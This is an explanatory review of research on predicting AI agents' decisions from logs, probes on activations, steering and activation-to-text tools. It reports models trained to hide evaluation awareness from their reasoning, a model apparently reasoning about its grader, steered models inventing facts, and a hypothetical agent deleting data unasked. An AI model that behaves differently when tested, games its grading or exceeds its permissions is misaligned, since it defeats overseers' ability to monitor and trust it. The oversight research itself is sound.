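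Whenever the inequality fails for every pair of decisions, Bellot and colleagues can construct two world models that fit the record but lead to opposite choices. A better analysis of the same record would therefore not help without further assumptions. Some of these models are far-fetched, though. The 38% figure requires that adding a tag to an untagged database makes every deletion of it a failure. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that covering every compatible model may be a limitation of their bounds, and they contrast this approach with work by Yoshua Bengio and others that gives each candidate model a probability. Assigning probabilities can make a forecast more precise, but the forecast then depends on which models the forecaster considers plausible.

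### The paper's medical example

Bellot and colleagues use an AI system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Z is a yes-or-no measure of blood pressure, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. Patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. The system is about to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them. Each pair of entries below shows whether the patient does well on treatment 0 and on treatment 1.

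| Patient type | Z in the past | Past results | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | 0 | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | 0 | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | 0 | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| Share who do well | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

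Both models give the same past results, and they agree about types 1 and 4, for whom the drug changes nothing. But the system would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. The inequality puts treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any data it could lie between −1 and 1, so the past results narrow the range but don't determine which treatment the system would choose.

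### Relaxing the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues recalculated these limits under weaker assumptions. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest possible advantage over it is above zero.

| Assumption | Lowest gap, 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
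| The agent pursues a closely related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The observer knows only how common Z = 1 will be (90%) | −0.55 | −1 |
| The observer knows only that Z will change | −1 | −1 |

The second row relaxes grounding. Its figures come from random sampling, which can miss the extremes, and direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9. Grounding errors are likely to be largest for actions the agent has rarely tried. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that when past actions vary too little, a learned model can predict the results of the agent's usual actions accurately but those of other actions much less accurately.

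In the third row, the agent has learned to pursue something other than the Y that the observer measures. The calculation assumes that when Y is good, the agent's own goal is also met at least 90% of the time. If the observer knows nothing about how Y relates to that goal, both limits fall to −1 and the record is useless for predicting a decision in the new environment.

The last two rows concern what people know about the change. Knowing that the patients will be older is not enough if nobody can say how that affects their blood pressure. Knowing that 90% of the new patients will have Z = 1, instead of 40%, restores some information about one of the two gaps. The analysis also assumes that the agent knows about the change. If nobody told the database agent that the engineers had added the tags, it would treat them like the old ones and delete under either explanation, so keeping it ignorant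 would make it easier to predict.

An agent may also fail to choose the option it considers best. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by requiring the gap to exceed a threshold λ, below which the agent can't reliably tell two options apart. With 80% of databases tagged, the guaranteed gap was 0.08, so the forecast would be unsafe to rely on if λ were 0.1. Random sampling can also lead a language model to take an action it usually avoids, and this limits every forecast.

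An observer may be unable to tell from an agent's log why the agent performed badly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that no number of recorded episodes can separate losses due to a poor decision procedure from losses due to a wrong world model, even if the observer knows both the procedure and the model. The difference can lie entirely in actions the agent never tried. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns that a model reconstructed from an agent's behaviour may make that behaviour look rational and still misdescribe the environment.

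Other assumptions are harder to relax. An agent trained never to delete anything without approval follows that rule regardless of expected utility, so the inequality doesn't describe it. The causal models also exclude feedback loops. A real log is finite, so the observer's probabilities would contain errors.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

The same method shows what a record can reveal about an agent's beliefs about its own decisions. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair to someone if, according to M̂, that person would have done equally well as a member of another group. The fairness gap Υ is the expected utility that people in group z₀ would have had in group z₁, minus what they actually have. Its limits are

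−E_d[Y | z₀, c] ≤ Υ(d, c) ≤ 1 − E_d[Y | z₀, c].

If people in group z₀ do well 70% of the time, the gap could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range is always 1 wide and includes zero, so no record can show whether an agent believes its decisions are unfair or close to fair. Behaviour reveals more about direct discrimination, which compares the two groups with the agent's other inputs held fixed.

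For harm, the question is how often a person would have done well under a baseline decision d₀ but does badly under d. The limits that follow from this definition are

max(0, E_d₀[Y | c] − E_d[Y | c]) ≤ Ω(d, d₀, c) ≤ min(E_d₀[Y | c], 1 − E_d[Y | c]).

The formula in the preprint is different, apparently by mistake, since it gives a harm of 1 when both decisions always succeed. In the medical example, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The system could therefore believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients. In both models in the table, the figure is 20%, because only type 3 does worse on treatment 1.

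### What knowledge of the agent's model would add

Either of two facts about the agent's world model would let the observer predict its decision in the database example. If the observer knew that no hidden variable in M̂ affects both the tag and the user's satisfaction, the preference gap would be exactly +0.35, and the agent would delete. If the observer knew that the tag has no effect of its own in M̂, the gap would be −0.10, and the agent would ask. Without either fact, the gap could lie anywhere from −0.46 to +0.74. Bellot and colleagues prove a similar result for partial knowledge of this kind, which narrows the limits but does not always reduce them to one number.

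More varied observations can supply some of this knowledge. The engineers could tag a few databases at random and let the agent learn from the results, which would show whether the tag itself makes deletion safer. Bellot and colleagues prove that grounding an agent in several environments gives limits at least as tight as grounding it in one.

Observers can learn still more if they choose the agent's goals. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. Another version, *General agents contain world models* (2025), adds that the method can recover the agent's own model, even a mistaken one, if the agent's behaviour is sufficiently consistent with it. The original proof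 assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which rules out the hidden variable that made the tag ambiguous. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to environments the agent can only partly observe.

A forecaster also needs to know the agent's goal. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a drone that could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even a drone delivering a pizza would set it down in traffic if its map marked a highway as the address.

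Access to a model's internals could, in principle, reveal both its goals and its beliefs, but not every measurement would help. A probe that detects whether the agent has noticed the tag can't distinguish the two explanations, because the agent notices the tag under both. A probe trained to predict deletions in the old sessions might do no better, because tags and deletions went together in those sessions under either explanation. To predict what the agent will do after the engineers tag everything, the probe would have to detect whether the agent treats the tag as protection or only as a sign that nobody needs the database.

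## Reading a choice from activations before the model reasons

Like a log, a probe relies on past sessions, but it uses the network's activations as well as the outcomes. If a probe is accurate before the model has written any reasoning, the activations already contain something that predicts the decision. Researchers have found tasks where such an early probe is right nearly every time, and one where it does little better than a word count.

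### Building a probe

Suppose the database agent's engineers have records of 400 sessions. They label each session 1 if the agent deleted the database and 0 if it asked first. They then run the network over each session's text again and save the activations at one layer and one token, which gives them several thousand numbers per session. For an early forecast, the natural choice of token is the last one in the prompt.

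One way to connect the lists to the labels is logistic regression:

P(delete) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, and w · x is the sum of each activation times its weight. The function σ turns this sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and the constant b to fit the probabilities to the labels, usually by minimizing log loss.

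A simpler method subtracts the average activations in sessions where the agent asked from the average in sessions where it deleted:

w = μ_delete − μ_ask.

If each list had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for deletions and (1, 2) for questions, w would be (2, −1). Engineers can score a new session by the cosine of the angle between its activations and w, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Activations of (2, 1) would score 0.6 and activations of (1, 3) would score −0.14. Engineers can use these scores to rank sessions and calculate an AUROC, but the scores aren't probabilities, so to get a forecast they would still have to work out how often the agent deletes at each score.

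The probe then has to predict sessions it wasn't trained on. This matters more than usual because each list of activations often has more numbers than there are sessions, so a logistic regression can separate the training sessions perfectly even with shuffled labels. Researchers also tend to train probes at many layers, and if they pick the layer with the best test score, that score is partly luck.

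Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, guarded against both problems. They chose the layer using only the training data, and they trained extra probes on shuffled labels to measure how accurate a probe could be by chance. These probes reached about 29% accuracy on a choice among five categories, where guessing is right 20% of the time. They also trained a classifier on the words of the prompt alone as a baseline.

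### Choices that a probe can read early

*Therefore I am. I Think* tested the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. For each request, a model could call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The team trained logistic regressions at about every fourth layer and at nine points between the end of the prompt and the first token after the reasoning.

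At the end of the prompt, a probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark. AUROC dropped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, but was close to 1 again by the end. In more than 80% of cases, the probe at the end of the prompt and the probe at the end of the reasoning predicted the same decision.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for models' answers to yes-or-no questions in activations from before the models reasoned. They used five models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by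 step:", and the researchers took activations at the final colon. They built difference-of-means probes from 500 questions per task and tested them on 500 others.

| AUROC before reasoning | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
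| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logic | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

A careful reader of the prompts might have predicted many of these decisions too. In one tool-calling example, the user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. One of the two benchmarks mixes requests that no available tool can satisfy with simple requests that one tool can. A probe could score well on it by detecting whether the tool fits the request, even if the network had not yet settled on a response. Similarly, a probe could detect the anachronism in a sentence that puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. Neither paper's main results include a text baseline to check this.

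### A decision that appears at the end

Mendi and Bent did have a text baseline, and their results were very different. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed synthetic conversations among several people and had to decide at given moments whether to speak or stay silent. At about 13% of the moments in the dataset, the assistant had something useful to add, such as correcting a wrong date.

At the end of the prompt, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, compared with 0.631 for the text baseline, a gap well within the margin of error. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and was 0.976 at the end.

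The method can find an early decision when there is one. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision without reasoning first. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that version's decisions with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a text baseline.

From the reasoning model's activations before it began reasoning, a probe could tell which of five kinds of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. Its accuracy, averaged over the five kinds, was 51% before the reasoning and 34% by the end, not far above the 29% from shuffled labels. So the network seems to have encoded what was missing from the conversation well before anything in it showed whether the model would speak.

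This evidence comes from 196 three-line excerpts. On full conversations, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal that the text baseline didn't account for. The jump at the end is also ambiguous, because by then the model has written out its reasoning. That reasoning may already state that the model should stay silent, and the probe may be picking up that statement. The text baseline can't rule this out because it covered only the prompt.

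### Why a choice may form early or late

Interrupting a model's reasoning can also show when it settles on an answer, without using a probe. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged in one step.

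On mathematics, logic and science problems, gemma-4-26B often reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues left out problems the models could solve without reasoning, so many answers would probably form earlier on a more ordinary mix of questions.

The early probe's accuracy seems to depend largely on how many steps separate the prompt from the answer. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the logic task from 65.4% to 89.6%, but on anachronisms only from 87.4% to 87.8%. The early probe did worse on logic, as expected if the model works out those answers as it writes. But Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning on the logic task, and its early probe was even weaker. That model was right only 62% of the time, so many of its answers may have been near-guesses that depended on random draws, which no probe at the prompt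 can predict.

Training matters too, as the version of Qwen3-8B that answered immediately shows. Cox and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on long reasoning leads a model to find its answer in its written reasoning rather than while processing the prompt. When they tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, early AUROC was considerably lower than for the other models on every task except anachronisms. Yet *Therefore I am. I Think* reports reading the same model's tool choices early. The tasks may explain the difference, because matching a request to a list of tools takes less work than a deduction.

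If these patterns hold for agents, a probe could read the database agent's decision early when the agent's instructions forbid any deletion without approval, but only later if the agent had to compare dates in several logs to find out whether anyone still used the database. An early probe would then be least reliable in the cases where engineers most need a forecast.

### Moving a probe to other data

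Engineers often have to use a probe on cases unlike the ones they trained it on. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues tested how well probes work on such cases in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognized that it was being tested, and to leave any mention of the test out of its reasoning. Anyone can check this decision by looking for the sign in the output.

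The team built ten probes using the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant, and applied them to the altered one. The best probe was built from reasoning texts in which the original model had mentioned a test. Applied just before the altered model began to reason, it had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. It reached 0.794 on ordinary chats and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two datasets made for studying whether models recognize tests.

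Four other probes came from contrasting prompts, such as one telling the model it was talking to a user and one saying it was talking to an evaluator. Three of these were borrowed from earlier work. All four had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, no better than guessing.

One borrowed probe, TH-16, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on BBH, but this fell to 0.427 a few tokens later, at the start of the reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues found that every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that this word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. A high score on BBH may therefore reflect only the wording of the prompt.

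When the team reran prompts, the altered model was consistent about whether it used the sign. Chance therefore does not explain the poor results elsewhere, and the best possible score must have been well above 0.661. A probe trained on the altered model, with the sign as its label, might have come much closer to that score. The experiment shows that probes can fail when they have to detect a concept in a different model and on different prompts from those they were trained on.

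Probes can also fail to transfer within a single model. When Mendi and Bent applied a probe trained on three-line excerpts to full conversations, it performed near chance. Probes trained on the full conversations could still read the decision after the reasoning, so the information was present in a form the first probe could not use.

Scalena and colleagues had more success with probes trained on competition mathematics to detect whether a model had reached its final answer. On new problems of the same kind, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected this point, the commitment boundary, in 92% of reasoning texts and fired too early in 6%. On harder mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions, it detected the boundary in 69% to 97% and fired too early in 3% to 20%. These probes detect only whether a model has settled on an answer, and the signs of this may vary less between subjects than the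 signs of which answer it has chosen.

A probe trained on the database agent's sessions from a test server might mainly have learned how test servers name their files. The engineers can find out only by checking the probe on labelled sessions from the live server.

### What steering shows

A property can be readable from activations without affecting what the model does next. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the output, a technique called steering. They take a direction such as the difference of means, v, and add a multiple of it to the activations h while the model runs:

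h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. *Therefore I am. I Think* builds v from activations at the end of the prompt and tests it on 100 new cases for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
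|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect did not come from disturbing the activations alone.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In the "Baby Shark" example, the steered model reasoned that the volume tool must be the way to play the song, and it set the volume to 100. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, two other language models judged how its reasoning had changed. In 53 of the 58 cases where they agreed, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to support the call.

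Cox and colleagues steered models along their probe directions and also along random directions of equal length at right angles to them. The probe direction changed more answers in every comparison. The random directions also changed some answers, often about half at high strengths, which is the rate expected from guessing. Under steering, one model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and accepted a sentence on that basis. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the model gave the opposite answer to the one it supported.

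These experiments show that pushing activations in a particular direction can change a decision, but not that the model had already decided by the end of the prompt. Both teams built the direction from activations at that point but kept adding it while the model wrote. Cox and colleagues added it even at the tokens of the final answer, and they acknowledge that it may have partly acted on the choice of those tokens directly. They suggest stopping the push just before the answer to separate this direct effect from earlier ones. A strong push can also put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, and its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally decides.

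A direction that steers a model well may still be useless for forecasting. Donnelly and colleagues used TH-16 for both purposes. On ordinary chats, steering towards "evaluation" raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it to 0.9%. As a probe just before the reasoning, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, which is about chance. Presumably, steering moved the model along an axis that affects its output, but the differences between prompts that normally determine whether the sign appears lay along other axes.

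Cox and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS-20B's answers on the anachronisms task from its activations before it reasoned, with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect. The model may not use the direction that predicts its answers, or the steering may have been poorly suited to this model. The failed steering is consistent with both explanations.

### Whether the reasoning still matters

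A probe may be able to predict a decision before the reasoning starts because the reasoning reliably leads to that decision. Successful prediction therefore doesn't show that the reasoning has no effect. Anyone who sees a pupil start on 17 × 23 can predict an answer of 391, but the pupil still has to do the multiplication. Likewise, an agent with a clear rule against deletions may reason its way to the rule every time, and a probe that detects the rule in the prompt will predict the result.

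To test whether reasoning affects a model's answer, Cox and colleagues removed or changed it. They first replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models seldom needed the text. They then substituted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the wrong answer. On anachronisms, where early probes predicted the answer almost perfectly, this changed between 52% and 78% of the answers, so the models often abandoned their early answer when the reasoning was wrong.

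An experiment in *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) suggests that a model's default answer can also give way to the right one. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is correct because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in ten. Jo used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, to examine six of those ten runs. In five of them, its output was still "walk" just before Qwen3-8B recommended driving. The second model usually output "drive" when given unrelated activations, so a general bias toward "walk" doesn't explain this result. Six runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how the choice read from a model's activations can differ from its eventual decision.

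In the conversation task, Qwen3-8B needed to reason to make sensible decisions. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Mendi and Bent take the difference between these rates as the effect of the first half's content. Much of the remaining change came from disturbing the format, so deleting a model's reasoning can make its content seem more important than it is.

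Steering results also suggest that the reasoning influences the decision. On When2Call, the strongest steering towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned and 29% when it didn't. The two rates should have been closer if the reasoning had no influence, although reasoning also made the text longer, which gave the steering more tokens to act on.

Some reasoning does appear to have little effect on the answer, but it comes after the answer has formed. Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the commitment boundary, and in 61% when they came before it. The comparison is slightly uneven, because when the team altered numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so the model could not correct itself.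 Still, the model often questioned and rechecked its answer after the boundary, with almost no effect on the result.

An agent also receives information during a session that was not in its prompt. If the database agent runs a command to check when anyone last opened the database, the result arrives after the early probe reading. The engineers would have to take another reading once the agent has processed the result, and by then it may be one command away from deleting the data.

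## Whether reading internals beats reading the transcript

Engineers have to train a new probe, which outputs a single number, for each decision they want to forecast. Researchers have also built general tools that turn activations into words, which might reveal why an agent is about to delete a database even if nobody knew what to look for. The text baseline for these tools is a forecast from the transcript alone (the prompt and the model's output). In a direct test, three of the tools did no better than this baseline. Yet the small forecasters that Levy and colleagues trained on a model's past behaviour beat much larger models that read the same transcripts.

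### Tools that turn activations into words

A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations h at one token into a weighted sum of fixed directions, known as features:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Training finds the directions v₁ to vₙ, which may number in the tens of thousands. For any one token, nearly all the weights a₁ to aₙ are zero, so the output is a short list of active features. The features have no names at first, so a language model usually labels each one based on the passages that activate it, such as "commands that delete files". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a good label for one set of texts can be wrong for another.

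An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The user supplies the activations from part of a transcript and a question, such as whether the model is treating the database as unused, and the oracle answers in English. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists invented details and vague answers among the weaknesses of current oracles. An oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and base its answer on that text, which the user could have read directly.

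*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder, a tool that needs neither labels nor questions. It consists of two language models. One receives the activations h at a token and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activations. Training adjusts both models to minimize the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², so the description has to contain enough information to recover the activations.

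That training doesn't check whether the descriptions are true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that with training, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

Suppose one of these tools produces the phrase "abandoned database, safe to clean up" just before the agent issues a delete command. Nobody can look up the true cause of the deletion to check this explanation. But if it is right, adding a recent login to the server's records should make the agent less likely to delete, and engineers can test that by running the agent on the edited records. An explanation passes the test of "counterfactual simulatability" if it helps someone correctly predict what the model would do if its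 input were different.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that produces counterfactual questions with known answers. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, and then adds min. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although it can return anything from 2 to 11. The parameter names had apparently misled the model, since it made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses but in only one of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference.

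CHIVE first draws 30 responses to each prompt, with most prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, draws 30 new responses for each, and has another model count how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge model checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation of the behaviour. An investigation for the evaluation data cost about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

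The team treated the measured effects of the edits, not the explanations, as correct. It turned these effects into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims weren't easy to dismiss, because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying. After the team removed vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once and results it couldn't reproduce, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

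Because of the gap between 15 and 50 points, chance has little effect on the labels, so a forecaster who could run the edited prompts would reach an AUROC close to 1. Nobody knows how close a forecaster can get without running them.

### Three tools and no improvement

The main forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other versions of the test, it could also make up to five calls to one of the tools. With the activation oracle, each call covered one stretch of text and one question. With the other tools, each call covered up to 32 tokens and returned either a description of each token's activations or its 15 most active features. The forecaster could not edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

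| AUROC on claims about Gemma | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any forecaster's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. The tools also did not help with claims about a second model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more calls or more tokens per call made no difference, and neither did an overnight search by another model for better instructions. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the score from the transcript alone rose to 0.87, and the tools still did not improve it.

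The tools changed some individual forecasts, sometimes for the better. Gemma had recommended MiniLM as the best small model for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its answer if the prompt required the chatbot to reply in natural language. From the transcript alone, Opus put the probability of a change at 0.50. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about which models can write, so Opus lowered its forecast to 0.25, and Gemma did keep recommending models like MiniLM.

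In another case, Gemma called a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus concluded that changing the default would have no effect and lowered its forecast from 0.56 to 0.32, but the change stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc".

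Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because their outputs almost never connected a cause to its effect. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but the transcript already showed both. A judge model searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for statements that the first caused the second, and found them for 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to a forecast based on the transcript raised its AUROC by 0.001.

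When the descriptions changed Opus's answer, they usually moved it towards "no effect". Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, and its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. Opus may have taken the lack of any stated connection as evidence that there was none.

### Where the tools may still help

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, the word may show up in its activations even if it isn't in the prompt. An auditor can find it by looking for a concept unrelated to the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

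Most behaviours in the study were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, while developers use the tools on more complicated conduct. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers examining Claude Opus 4.8 during training used descriptions of its activations to find cases where it seemed to reason about how its work would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. A model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than the reason for a coding mistake.

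Karvonen and colleagues also note that their test requires questions whose answers researchers can check by running the model, whereas developers mostly need the tools when they have no such check. Developers also often want to know what a model believed rather than what it would have done otherwise, but beliefs often matter because of what they imply about how the model would act in other situations. For example, if a tool indicates that an agent thought it was allowed to delete a database, this is reassuring only if the agent would have left the database alone had it thought deletion was not allowed. The study gives little reason to trust the tools on that point, and the team recommends treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive.

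Some researchers defend the tools as a source of explanations that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that forecasters need much help coming up with explanations. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of an odd behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the cause at least 60% of the time. The tools could still be useful for scanning many transcripts for something unusual.

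Better tools might answer counterfactual questions more accurately, but there is no sign of this yet. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they used an autoencoder's description of its activations to judge whether the mark had caused the error. They then improved the autoencoder by giving it activations from more layers and earlier tokens, and by penalizing false statements. Its scores rose on most of their tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done given a different prompt. Activations show how the network processed one prompt, but its response to another also depends on weights that were less important for the first.

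Bazzani and Mossing also show how much a tool's value depends on who would otherwise read the text. Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying a writer's native language, or when a book was written, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the tool had revealed something that Qwen3-8B couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

A forecaster may also find nothing relevant in a description, or mistake a guess for a fact. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai reports a test in which a natural-language autoencoder described Qwen 2.5 7B's activations for every token of prompts that asked for a story. A judge model picked out statements that predicted something about the story rather than only repeating the prompt, and 60.8% of these predictions came true. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often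 plausible guesses would come true. For example, a guess that a story about a lighthouse keeper will include a storm is quite likely to be right. The descriptions also gave no answer to more than 95% of the questions the team had prepared about the stories.

Activation oracles answer the user's question, but possibly on the wrong grounds. Bai's team asked an oracle it had trained on a narrow set of tasks whether a conversation looked like a test. The oracle answered that this was likely, citing the "structured format" and the mention of a specific layer, but both were features of its own prompt, not the conversation. Versions trained more broadly did not make this error.

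### Training a copy of the model to forecast

Besides their forecaster for Qwen3.5-2B, Levy and colleagues trained a copy of a larger reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to forecast the original's behaviour from the transcript of a single run. The original model answered fact-checking questions, logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. Levy and colleagues did not try to put activations into words.

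One of their two forecasts was rerun consistency, the chance that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer. If c of n runs gave an answer, each of those runs has a measured consistency of

(c − 1) / (n − 1).

For example, if the database agent deletes in eight of ten runs and asks a question in the other two, the consistency is 7/9 (0.78) for a run that ended in deletion and 1/9 (0.11) for a run that ended in a question.

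The other forecast was counterfactual sensitivity, which measures how much an answer depends on each part of the prompt. If the model gives the answer in a share r of runs, and in a share r′ after researchers remove one part, the sensitivity to that part is

(r − r′) / r,

with negative values counted as zero. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 90% of runs, but in only 30% if the engineers remove the sentence saying that the disk is nearly full. The sensitivity to that sentence is then 0.67.

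The forecaster started with OLMo's weights and a small added network that turned activations into a forecast, and training adjusted both. To forecast sensitivity, the team placed a second copy of the prompt after the answer and took the forecasts from that copy's activations, because the first copy's activations can't reflect the reasoning or the answer, which come later in the text.

The table shows how well each method ranked the cases for OLMo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same transcripts but had no training on OLMo's behaviour.

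| Rank correlation | Rerun consistency | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of OLMo | 0.571 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.672 |
| OLMo without extra training (better of two prompts) | 0.159 | 0.226 |

The trained copy used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computation. Its lead was large on rerun consistency but small on sensitivity, and varied between subjects. On logic puzzles, its correlation with rerun consistency was 0.627, compared with 0.069 for Opus. On fact-checking, Opus did slightly better, with 0.607 against 0.580. No method did well on the mathematical problems, where the trained copy reached only 0.140.

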